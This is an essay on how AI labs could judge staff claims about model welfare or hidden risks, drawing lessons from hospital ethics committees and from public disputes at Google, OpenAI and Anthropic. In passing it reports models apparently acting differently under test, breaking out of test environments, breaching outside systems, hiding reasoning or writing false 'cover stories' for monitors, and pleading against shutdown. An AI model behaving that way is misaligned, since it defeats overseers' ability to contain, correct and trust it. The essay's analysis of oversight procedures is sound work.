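# How AI labs could adjudicate staff claims about model welfare or hidden risks: lessons from hospital ethics committees

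## Hospital ethics committees and the claims AI labs must judge

An employee at an AI lab may conclude that a model is suffering, or that it poses a danger the company has missed or played down, but be unable to convince colleagues. The colleagues have often seen the same evidence and interpreted it differently, and no test would settle the matter for both sides. The lab must still choose how to respond. If the employee thinks it responded badly, the dispute may end up with a regulator or in the newspapers, as several already have.

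Hospitals have dealt with roughly similar disputes since the 1970s. A hospital ethics committee is a group of doctors, nurses, social workers and others that advises on, and sometimes decides, disputed ethical questions about patients' care. Nearly every US hospital now has one or something like it, and researchers have studied them for four decades. To adjudicate a staff claim is to reach a reasoned finding on it by a set procedure, whether or not the finding binds anyone. A lab that wants to do this can learn a good deal from hospitals' experience, including their mistakes.

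### What a claim can contain

A staff claim may involve an alleged rule violation, a disputed fact, a disputed value judgment, or a mix of these. Most companies have a misconduct hotline, but it is suited only to alleged rule violations.

An engineer might find that her manager approved a model's release without running a test that the company's safety rules require. An investigator can read the rule, pull the release records, interview the manager and report whether anyone ran the test. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) sets out much the same steps for investigating misconduct, which are to gather documents, interview those involved and then determine whether a violation of law or policy occurred.

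Suppose a researcher suspects that a model behaves well in safety tests only because it can tell them apart from ordinary use. Her colleagues have read the same transcripts and think she is seeing patterns in noise. Nobody has broken a rule. An investigator who interviewed the whole team would learn that everyone is sincere, but not how the model behaves outside a test. The lab needs an experiment to find that out, and people competent to design it and interpret the results.

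People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about values. Imagine a team that agrees that a certain kind of training makes a model produce long passages of apparent distress, and that nobody knows whether the model feels anything. They also agree on what the lab would give up by changing the training. One member thinks the lab should change it as a precaution, and the others disagree. No document could settle this argument, because it is about how much weight to give to suffering that may not exist. Hotline staff would close both this case and that of the researcher worried about test behavior with "no violation found", which would be true, without resolving either one.

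Hospitals already sort requests along these lines. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a large public health system with an ethics consultation service in every medical center. In ethics consultation, a committee, a small team or a single consultant handles one live case. The VA's primer for ethics consultants directs an allegation that an employee is backdating health records to the compliance officer, and the question "Will this patient regain decision-making capacity?" to a clinician. The ethics service keeps ethical concerns, which the primer defines as uncertainty or conflict about values. When a request mixes law and ethics, the consultant splits it and sends the legal part to counsel. The VA's leaflet *Not sure what to do?* (2023) also tells patients that ethics consultants do not investigate misconduct. The primer's reason is that a service cannot do its job if it comes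 to be seen as the "ethics police".

*Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals* (Danis, Fox and colleagues, 2021) found that nearly all hospital ethics programs covered clinical ethics, but only 29% covered regulatory compliance and 12.6% research ethics. Other offices usually do that work, and they tend to operate in isolation from one another. The drawback of this separation is that a claim raising several kinds of issue can end up with no office responsible for it. This seems a likely failure at a lab, where one memo might allege a skipped test, a dangerous capability and an unacceptable trade-off.

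### Model welfare and hidden risk

Model welfare means the interests an AI system has for its own sake, such as an interest in not suffering, if it can have any. In *Exploring model welfare* (2025), a post about its new research program on the subject, Anthropic wrote that there was no scientific consensus on whether current or future AI systems could be conscious, or on how to approach the question.

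A hidden risk is a danger from a model or a company practice that decision makers do not know about, or that a staff member thinks they underrate. For example, a model might have an ability that the lab's tests failed to bring out, or the company might rely on a monitoring system that nobody has checked since the last model.

The first difference between the two kinds of claim is that a hidden risk might harm people, while a model welfare claim concerns harm to the model itself, and part of the dispute is whether the model can be harmed at all. OpenAI's policy defines an AI safety concern as a risk of harm to "our customers, third parties or society", which covers most hidden risks but not harm to the model.

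The difference also affects how an argument can end. People who disagree about a hidden risk usually agree that the harm would be bad, and argue over how likely it is and how much risk to accept. Events may eventually prove one side right, though perhaps too late to help. But a lab could run a model for years without seeing anything that showed whether the model had suffered.

The same observation can support both kinds of claim. If a model produces pleas not to be shut down, one employee may see a sign of distress and another a sign that the model will resist human control. Their remedies may conflict, because the natural response to the second concern is to repeat the tests that may be causing the distress.

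### How hospitals came to have ethics committees

Histories of hospital ethics committees usually start in Seattle in 1962. According to *Why Did Hospital Ethics Committees Emerge in the US?* (Aulisio, 2016), the physician Belding Scribner had made long-term kidney dialysis possible but had only 17 outpatient places, far too few for the patients who needed one. He saw that medical knowledge could establish who needed dialysis but not who should get it, so he appointed a committee to choose. Most of its members were lay people, including a minister, a housewife, a banker and a labor leader. They weighed age, sex, marital status, income and net worth, among other things. When the press found out, the group became notorious as the "Seattle God Committee".

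The modern committee owes more to the case of Karen Ann Quinlan, who was 21 when friends found her unconscious in April 1975. She never regained consciousness. Her parents eventually asked the hospital to take her off the respirator, but her doctors refused because they regarded this as euthanasia. In *In Re Quinlan* (1976), the New Jersey Supreme Court made her father her guardian and set out a procedure for withdrawing life support. If the guardian, the family and the attending physicians all favored withdrawal, the physicians were to consult the hospital's "Ethics Committee" or a similar body. If that body agreed that she had no reasonable possibility of returning to a "cognitive, sapient state", the hospital could withdraw life support without civil or criminal liability for anyone involved.

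The court took the idea from an article by a pediatrician, Karen Teel, who had proposed a regular forum in which doctors could share responsibility for such judgments. According to Heitman (1995), in *Institutional Ethics Committees*, the judges also took from Teel the mistaken impression that hospitals commonly had such committees. They called the new body an ethics committee but asked it for a prognosis, which is a factual question for neurologists. This caused years of confusion about what the committees were for. A lab could easily repeat the mistake if it sent every contested claim to one panel without first asking what sort of dispute it was.

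The judges liked that a committee would spread responsibility for a hard decision, but critics objected to this. The lawyer George Annas called the ruling "legal comfort for doctors", and others worried that a body dominated by health professionals would protect those professionals and the institution ahead of the patient.

The President's Commission, a federal advisory body, took up the question in *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment* (1983). According to Heitman, the commissioners rejected routine court review of these decisions as too slow, costly, adversarial and public. They wanted hospitals to have their own procedures and saw an ethics committee as one possibility. But they thought nobody had studied the committees enough to justify recommending them, much less requiring them.

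They had grounds for caution. Stuart Youngner and colleagues telephoned 602 hospitals for a survey printed in an appendix to the report. They found ethics committees in 17 of the 400 large hospitals and none of the 202 small ones, or about 1% of all US hospitals after weighting. The committees averaged about one case a year. Physicians made up 57% of the members, and most committees did not let patients attend or request a meeting. When asked how well their committees worked, the chairmen were all positive.

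Committees then spread quickly. Heitman cites surveys that found committees in 26% of hospitals in 1983 and 60% in 1985. Those surveys counted only the hospitals that replied, while Youngner's group had counted only committees that could take part in a live case before the final decision, so some of the jump from 1% probably comes from the difference in definition. Outside pressure contributed a good deal to the rest. In the early 1980s the federal government tried to regulate the treatment of severely impaired newborns, and medical associations offered local committees as an alternative to federal investigators. In 1992 the main accrediting body for US hospitals began to require some "mechanism" for handling ethical issues in patient care. By the end of the decade more than 90% of hospitals had a committee, and Danis and colleagues estimate that 97% now have an ethics program of some kind.

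*Clinical Ethics Consultation* (2016), in the AMA Journal of Ethics, points out that the accreditor never specified what a "mechanism" was. No federal law has required hospitals to have ethics committees. Heitman predicted that hospitals which set one up mainly to satisfy the rule would not have an active committee for some time. The growth figures measure only whether hospitals have a committee, not whether they use it.

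### What the committees do and who sits on them

Most committees have three functions. They educate staff, and often patients, about ethical questions in care. They write or review hospital policy, for example on when doctors may withhold resuscitation. They also consult on cases, either before a decision is made or afterwards, when those involved want to review what they did. Policy and education are meant to prevent some disputes. In most states the committee's view on a case is advisory, but a few state legislatures have given committees authority to make certain decisions.

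Hospital ethics committees typically have twelve to sixteen members, according to Hoffmann and Tarzian's *The role and legal status of health care ethics committees*. Nearly all include physicians, nurses and social workers, and many have administrators, board members or clergy. In a study of Maryland, Virginia and the District of Columbia, only about half the committees had a community representative, and fewer than half had a lawyer or a bioethicist.

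Who should sit on an ethics committee depends on how one sees its role. Some people see it as something like a jury, whose findings deserve respect because people of different backgrounds reached them together, and they want more members from the community. Others see it as a panel of experts and want more training in ethics. A lab would face the same choice, and the right answer depends partly on the kind of claim. People who know how a model's monitors work should judge whether it can evade them, but that expertise gives them no special authority on how much a small chance of suffering should count.

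### How far the comparison holds

Aulisio finds the same conditions behind the Seattle committee and the later court cases: technology that created new choices, questions that science alone could not answer, people with different values, and little time to decide. AI labs face all of these conditions, and the time pressure often comes from a planned release date. The stakes at a lab are at least as high, and for some hidden risks they are far higher.

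A lab employee who challenges the judgment of colleagues and managers is raising a kind of dispute that hospital ethics committees have less practice with. Hospital staff can bring cases, and a model bill printed with the 1983 survey would have given any staff member the right to request a review. But most cases concern life-sustaining treatment, and Hoffmann and Tarzian report that disputes between clinicians seem to surface less often than disputes with patients and families.

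A hospital case concerns an identifiable patient, whom a consultant can usually go and see. Relatives can report what she used to say about such situations, even if they disagree about what she meant, and someone has the authority to speak for her. With a model, it is unclear whether the patient would be the file of trained parameters, one of the thousands of copies running at a given moment, or a single conversation, and there is no family to ask. The possible victims of a hidden risk are people, but most are strangers who have never heard of the dispute.

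Doctors and nurses also belong to licensed professions whose standards do not come from their employers. The Quinlan court was willing to leave such decisions to hospitals because it expected them to follow "medical practice and prevailing standards". AI researchers need no license, and their field has no prevailing standard for when a model's apparent distress should stop a training run.

Hospital committees can also rely on a good deal of law. Since the case of Nancy Cruzan in 1990, US constitutional law has recognized a competent patient's right to refuse unwanted treatment, so a committee seldom has to work out from scratch whose wishes count. Gaps remain within this framework. For example, most states do not clearly define "terminally ill". AI labs have some law to draw on for claims about hidden risks. OpenAI's policy, for instance, refers staff to the California attorney general's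 hotline for reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues, but it names no authority that would take a complaint on a model's behalf.

Finally, disputes that hospital committees can't resolve can go to court. The Quinlan judges did not want families to go to court routinely, but they kept the courts open for real controversies. Under the 1983 model bill, a committee whose advice the patient or family rejected would have had to refer the case to a judge, along with its records. A committee needs only advisory power when someone independent can decide the cases its advice doesn't settle. If a lab set up a similar advisory committee for welfare claims, the final decision would rest with the executives whose product was in dispute.

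## Staff claims that reached the public

Google executives had to make a decision of this kind in 2022, after one of their engineers concluded that a chatbot was sentient. Most public disputes since then have been about risk. Some were about facts, such as whether a company's secrets were safe from thieves, and a competent internal panel might have settled them. Others were about strategy. A panel's finding will not settle a dispute between two people who agree on how dangerous the next model could be but disagree about whether the company should build it. That decision belongs to the executives and the board, and perhaps to governments.

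### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine was a software engineer in Google's Responsible AI organization. In the fall of 2021 he began testing whether LaMDA, the company's system for building chatbots, would produce discriminatory or hateful speech. Its replies about its feelings, its rights and its fear of being switched off persuaded him that it was a person. In *What is LaMDA and What Does it Want?*, a blog post from June 2022, he listed what he took to be its wishes, including that researchers ask for its consent before experimenting on it.

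Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, took his claim that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient to executives before it reached the public. In April 2022 he gave them a document called *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, with an edited transcript of conversations that he and a collaborator had held with the system. That June, Nitasha Tiku reported in the Washington Post that a vice president and the head of Google's Responsible Innovation group had looked into his claims and dismissed them. Google said that a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns under its published AI Principles and told him that there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient, "and lots of evidence against it". A spokesman added that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA, and that Google knew of nobody else who had made such sweeping claims about it.

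Google has not published the review, so outsiders cannot tell what the team would have counted as evidence of sentience, whether it ran any tests, or whether Lemoine had a chance to answer its objections.

Lemoine then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct by Google. On June 6 the company put him on paid leave for breaching its confidentiality policy. The Post's story and his transcript came out five days later. In July Google dismissed him, saying he had persistently violated employment and data security policies. In its statement, the company also called his claims "wholly unfounded" and said LaMDA had been through 11 reviews, but did not say that any of them had dealt with sentience.

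Lemoine doubted that science could resolve the dispute. In another post, *Scientific Data and Religious Opinions*, he wrote that sentience had no accepted scientific definition and that everyone involved, himself included, was relying on personal or religious beliefs. A panel could not have proved him right or wrong to his own satisfaction, but it could have examined narrower issues, such as how far his questions had led LaMDA to its answers. It could also have considered the request for consent separately. Lemoine argued that granting LaMDA's wishes would cost Google nothing, and the company could have checked that without deciding whether LaMDA felt anything.

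Google's executives had reasonable grounds to think Lemoine was mistaken, and any company would object to an employee publishing internal material. But they gave outsiders only their conclusion. A fuller written answer might have convinced more people that Google had taken the claim seriously. It probably would not have stopped Lemoine from publishing, because by then he saw himself as acting on LaMDA's behalf.

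### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign spies from stealing its models or research secrets.

In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that he showed the memo to some colleagues and members of the leadership, who mostly found it helpful. He said that after a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members, and the human resources department gave him an official warning for doing so.

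OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for leaking. By his account, the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He also said the company told him that the security memo was the reason it was firing him and not just warning him again.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they did not lead to his departure. She also rejected his description of the company's security. The Times had asked about a break-in in early 2023, when a hacker copied details from employees' internal discussions, and she said OpenAI had dealt with it and told its board before Aschenbrenner joined. He said the incident he described happened after the memo, so he and the spokeswoman may have been talking about different events.

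The dispute over OpenAI's security was probably the easiest of those described here to settle internally. A lab can hire security engineers to try to steal its own models and see how far they get. If their report goes straight to the board, an employee who doubts the company's security doesn't have to choose between dropping the matter and going over his managers' heads. Whether OpenAI retaliated against Aschenbrenner is a separate factual question. To settle it, someone independent of the managers who fired him would need to read the personnel records and interview those managers.

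### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, including four current employees who signed anonymously. The other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind.

The signatories claimed that people who knew a model was dangerous had no adequate place to report it. Confidentiality agreements kept those people from telling anyone except the company, which might be ignoring the problem. The signatories did not accuse any particular model of being dangerous. They asked labs to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organization. They also wanted a culture of open criticism, and no retaliation against employees who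 went public after other routes had failed.

The letter does not show who had complained or which routes they had tried. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had resigned from OpenAI that spring and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, even though refusing put his equity at risk. He later told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most kinds of work as well as people. He also thought the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

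OpenAI responded to the letter by saying that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline for staff. In May, after press reports about its exit agreements, it had begun releasing former employees from their promise not to criticize it.

Labs could meet most of the signatories' demands with an internal procedure, but not the demand for a route to regulators and an independent body. The signatories wanted that route because they did not trust companies to judge themselves. With a hotline, callers can stay anonymous, but the company still decides how to respond.

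### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jan Leike had already taken a dispute over strategy to the public. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his May 2024 resignation as OpenAI's head of alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time. So he had made his case inside OpenAI and lost. A panel could still have checked part of his complaint. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to research like his, and he said his team had struggled to get enough. Usage records would have shown whether OpenAI kept the promise, but not whether a fifth was the right amount.

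Jacob Coxon's complaint was broader. On September 8, 2026, he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed the stakes. He thought Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they did not trust any rival to be as careful.

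Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon considered the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone to develop this kind of AI.

He gave more detail to the news site Axios. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." The published interview mentions no internal complaint to Anthropic or OpenAI before he resigned, and no review by either company, so they may have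 had no claim to adjudicate.

Colleagues still at Anthropic then publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, posted in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that more senior employees are more concerned.

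These posts supported Coxon's claim about what people at the labs believe. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he had complained that executives and senior researchers chose their words in the press "to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. The posts are much weaker evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate, and he did not present it as a measurement.

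Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press, according to its story *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026). Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Both companies had paused some testing that summer after models broke out of test environments and got into real computer systems.

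Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied within days. He told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the software blogger paddo (2026). He also told CBS News, "We need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). Coxon had suggested that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, but Amodei wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing did not mean halting model training or technical progress.

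paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That seems too harsh, because Anthropic had already paused some work and because its reason for continuing deserves an answer. If Anthropic stopped alone, the companies still working at the frontier might be those least worried about the danger. Coxon thought that this reasoning was what kept the race going, while Hubinger accepted enough of it to stay.

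No panel inside Anthropic could have decided between the two sides. They largely agreed about the danger, and whether stopping would help depended on what other companies and governments did next. But Coxon also told Mills that a company under pressure might "skip steps in the oversight process", and a panel could check for that before every release by comparing the required steps with the completed ones. Finding no skipped steps would not have persuaded him to stay, since he had already said that he had seen no such compromise. The checks would still let the staff who stayed find out if his prediction started to come true.

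### David Robinson's departure from OpenAI

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches. In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026, he announced that he had left and argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarizes his complaint about OpenAI as one of culture rather than a missing rule. He thought that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and he wanted frontier labs to work with the rigor of a nuclear plant. Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) reports that he also told NPR that the "culture is broken".

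He mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026), which follows TechCrunch's report, quotes him as arguing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing in scale as systems become more capable. One of his examples was a breach that summer by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. The company has long argued that iterative deployment is useful because some problems appear only in use and are better found while systems are weaker.

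The press coverage does not make clear what Robinson had raised inside OpenAI before he resigned, who considered it or what they told him. This matters more in his case than in Coxon's, because much of what he described can be measured, and he had worked on enough launches to know where to look for the data. OpenAI could count its incidents and grade their severity to see whether the failures are growing. It could also check how many days its testers had with the final version of each model, and how often they asked for more time and did not get it.

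Such a review would have left the board or a regulator to decide whether a software company should meet the standards of a nuclear plant. It would also have needed to look for more than broken rules, because everyone can follow the rules and still do the work badly if the launch schedule is too tight.

### Dissent inside both companies

Two Axios reports from that fall describe a more general conflict between researchers and executives. In October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that a small group of elite researchers had gained extraordinary influence at OpenAI and other leading labs. Researchers and other employees said they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. Some of the researchers had also publicly criticized a pro-AI political group, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped his plan to give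 it another $25 million. At Anthropic, researchers complicated the company's efforts to make a deal with the Pentagon.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company had "a lot of debate" internally, "and that's a good thing". The spokesperson said the company ultimately based its policy positions on what it saw in its own technology and how quickly that technology was advancing. The report contains no reply from Anthropic.

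These researchers could influence strategy because they were hard to replace. Competition for the best of them had pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. A contractor, or a junior tester who has noticed something odd in a log, has little influence of this kind. Even a famous researcher's influence depends on how much the company fears losing her, not on whether she is right.

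The same report also describes a limit to OpenAI's tolerance. On October 1 the company fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. Bot Mutiny describes them as safety researchers and notes that TechCrunch reported no connection with Robinson's resignation. It is not publicly known whether any of them had raised a concern first.

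Google and OpenAI both cited breaches of confidentiality when they dismissed Lemoine and Aschenbrenner. Labs do have secrets worth protecting, and Aschenbrenner himself had complained that OpenAI protected them too poorly. But when the same managers reject a claim and then discipline the person who made it, colleagues can't tell whether the company is punishing the leak or the criticism, and the company will have trouble proving that its stated reason is honest, even if it is.

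In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. According to these sources, the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" about it for the humans monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees felt executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

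The sources are anonymous, and the report does not give the number from each company or how many had seen the tests themselves. It describes no formal complaint or review. Other outlets dropped some of the detail when they repeated the story. *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models* (Farrell, 2026) opens with employees "butting heads with executives", although Mills had described a debate in which the employees also disagreed with one another.

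OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and cited its decision to delay pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. The spokesperson also told those who wanted to keep the strongest models inside the company that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

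A panel could investigate much of this. It could have independent engineers repeat the containment tests and compare a model's written reasoning with its actions to see how often they differ. It could also find out whether the executives had read the test results before deciding on a release, which would be fairer to them than relying on employees' impressions. If the tests showed that a model was out of control, most people on both sides would presumably want to hold it back.

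The decision is harder when a model passes most of the tests and the lab's competitors are only a few months behind. Employees could then accept every finding in the panel's report and still disagree about whether to stop training.

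## What labs' published procedures do now

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for staff raising safety concerns. At either company, an employee who thinks someone broke a rule can expect an investigation, but one who thinks colleagues have misjudged a danger can expect less of a response. Neither company's published reporting rules mention concerns that a model is suffering. The law has much the same gap, so an employee who raises such a concern may have no legal protection from retaliation.

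### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI was the first leading lab to publish a policy of this kind, in October 2024, a few months after the controversy over its exit agreements. That version was three pages long. The January 2026 revision has 13, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI labs who want to speak up. The policy applies to contractors and interns as well as employees, and it separates misconduct from AI safety concerns.

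OpenAI's Compliance team oversees both tracks. It also manages the Integrity Line, a 24-hour reporting service that OpenAI opened in April 2024. Staff can report anonymously, and Compliance can still send them questions through the service.

Misconduct reports go through a conventional investigation. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to an investigating team. After the fact-finding, the investigator and the appropriate manager agree on the outcome. The person who made the report should get an update within 30 days. In cases of harassment or retaliation, someone may check on that person 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

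OpenAI wants staff to raise safety concerns first in ordinary research and launch discussions, because judging them takes a lot of context. An employee who is uncomfortable doing that, or who thinks an issue needs more attention, can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance then reviews the concern with subject experts. OpenAI describes the goal as finding out whether "the right decision makers" have made or are making the decision "based on sufficient information".

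If Compliance is satisfied on both points, it can let the decision stand. Otherwise it can take the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The Safety Advisory Group is an internal body that reviews decisions under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for severe risks. OpenAI says this process "is not considered a formal investigation".

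Compliance therefore doesn't decide whether the employee is right about the danger, because compliance officers are in no position to judge whether a model can recognize its safety tests. But they could escalate a case on the narrower ground that the people who approved the model lacked sufficient information. This is arguably true if a researcher suspects that a model behaves well only in tests and nobody has run an experiment that could show it.

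But the policy does not define "sufficient" or assign anyone to run the experiment. A less demanding reviewer could close the case after noting that the head of the safety team had read the researcher's memo.

The review offers even less when people agree on the facts but disagree about values. OpenAI invites staff who dislike a decision to consider whether it came from good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If it did, OpenAI writes, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." That is reasonable, but a hospital ethics committee would give its own advice on the disputed question, and OpenAI does not require anyone outside the chain of command to do so.

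The policy also promises less feedback to employees who use the safety track. The two-day and 30-day targets appear only in its part on misconduct. For safety concerns, Compliance promises to say when the review has ended and share outcomes "to the extent appropriate". The policy does not entitle the employee to written reasons, and it does not let her take the concern to the board committee herself if Compliance decides against it.

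The track a report goes down therefore matters a great deal, and the boundary between the tracks is hard to find. An engineer might report that her manager approved a release without a required test. OpenAI's policy lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as an example of a safety concern, and it also lists intentional violations of the company's AI safety policies as misconduct. She would get an investigation if the manager skipped the test on purpose and a more limited review if he forgot it, but she is unlikely to know which he did until someone has investigated. OpenAI could fix this by treating every alleged breach of a safety rule as misconduct until an investigator has established the facts.

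OpenAI also tells staff that they are always free to report to an outside authority, such as a regulator or Congress, without informing the company first. Its list of authorities does not include journalists or independent testing organizations, and it still forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures.

Where that limit falls is now in dispute. OpenAI fired three researchers in October 2026, and one of them says the company told him that he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). The company accuses all three of mishandling sensitive information, which they deny.

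### Anthropic's procedure for breaches of its safety policy

Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025. It covered only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its rules for managing catastrophic risk from its models. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that other wrongdoing came under separate policies that Anthropic had not yet made public. Reports went by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the RSP, and reports about that officer went to Anthropic's president.

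Anthropic issued a revised version internally in February 2026 and published it in March. According to the update log for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations.

The informal inquiry is a useful addition. An engineer who notices that a test is missing from the release records may not know whether the RSP required it, or whether someone ran an equivalent test under another name. She can ask without accusing anyone, and can still file a formal report if the answer doesn't satisfy her.

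Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains the main commitments on formal reports. Staff can report anonymously or under their own names, and can choose between at least two recipients, the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to that officer. If the report is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member, which is an improvement on sending it to the president.

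Anthropic commits to investigating every report promptly and documenting the report and its findings. It also gives the board a quarterly update on reports, including those it could not substantiate. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board and may tell the public.

Anthropic promises more here than OpenAI does for safety concerns. Even if a report leads to no action, someone must have investigated it and the directors will hear of it, though the RSP does not specify how much detail they get. The weak point is that the default investigator, the Responsible Scaling Officer, also approves releases and interprets the RSP, and so could end up investigating a decision he or she had approved. An employee who expects this conflict can choose the other executive. It is less clear whether a dispute over the officer's interpretation of a rule would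 count as a report about the officer's conduct, and so go to a director.

The procedure's narrow scope is a bigger problem for claims about hidden risks. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had fallen short of the letter of its RSP several times. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, which is potentially much more serious because a weak test can miss a dangerous ability. Anthropic judged that the tests were unlikely to have understated its models' abilities by much.

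An employee could report either lapse under the current procedure, but could not use the procedure to challenge Anthropic's conclusion that the second lapse had done little harm, because there is no rule about what the company must conclude.

Such disputes may become more common. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two competent people can reach different conclusions in such an assessment without either breaking the RSP.

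Anthropic's staff can also raise these disagreements by commenting on its draft Risk Reports, although the company does not present this as a complaints procedure. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out the dangers of its models and explaining why it thinks it can go ahead with them. It asks for internal feedback on the draft, particularly on gaps in the evidence and weaknesses in the method. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the feedback before deciding whether to approve the report. They must then pass it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. At least 200 employees receive the final report without redactions.

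An employee who thinks Anthropic has underrated a danger can expect her written objection to reach the directors, even if the chief executive rejects it. A nurse's written objection to a treatment decision would rarely reach the hospital's board. But nobody at Anthropic has to answer or test the employee's objection, and if she notices something just after one report comes out, she might wait months for the next.

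Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, a web page on its safety practices, lists two more channels, an emergency alert system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services and a general forum where staff can share concerns and suggest safety improvements. Staff could raise almost any claim in the forum, but the page does not identify anyone who must respond.

### Other labs and outside assessments

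Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by late January 2026, according to AIWI. Their procedures may still be good, but people considering a job there can't compare them, and outsiders can't check whether a company followed its own rules in a disputed case. Outsiders couldn't check this when Google reviewed Blake Lemoine's claim about LaMDA in 2022.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, has surveyed companies about their whistleblowing policies. Its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) compares eight companies, three of them Chinese. It dates from November 2025 and records that Anthropic had no public policy but planned to share more soon, which was out of date within weeks. In the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), companies list the people staff can report to, from managers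 and human resources to board members and independent third parties. These self-reported answers show which channels exist on paper, but little about how the recipients would handle a difficult claim.

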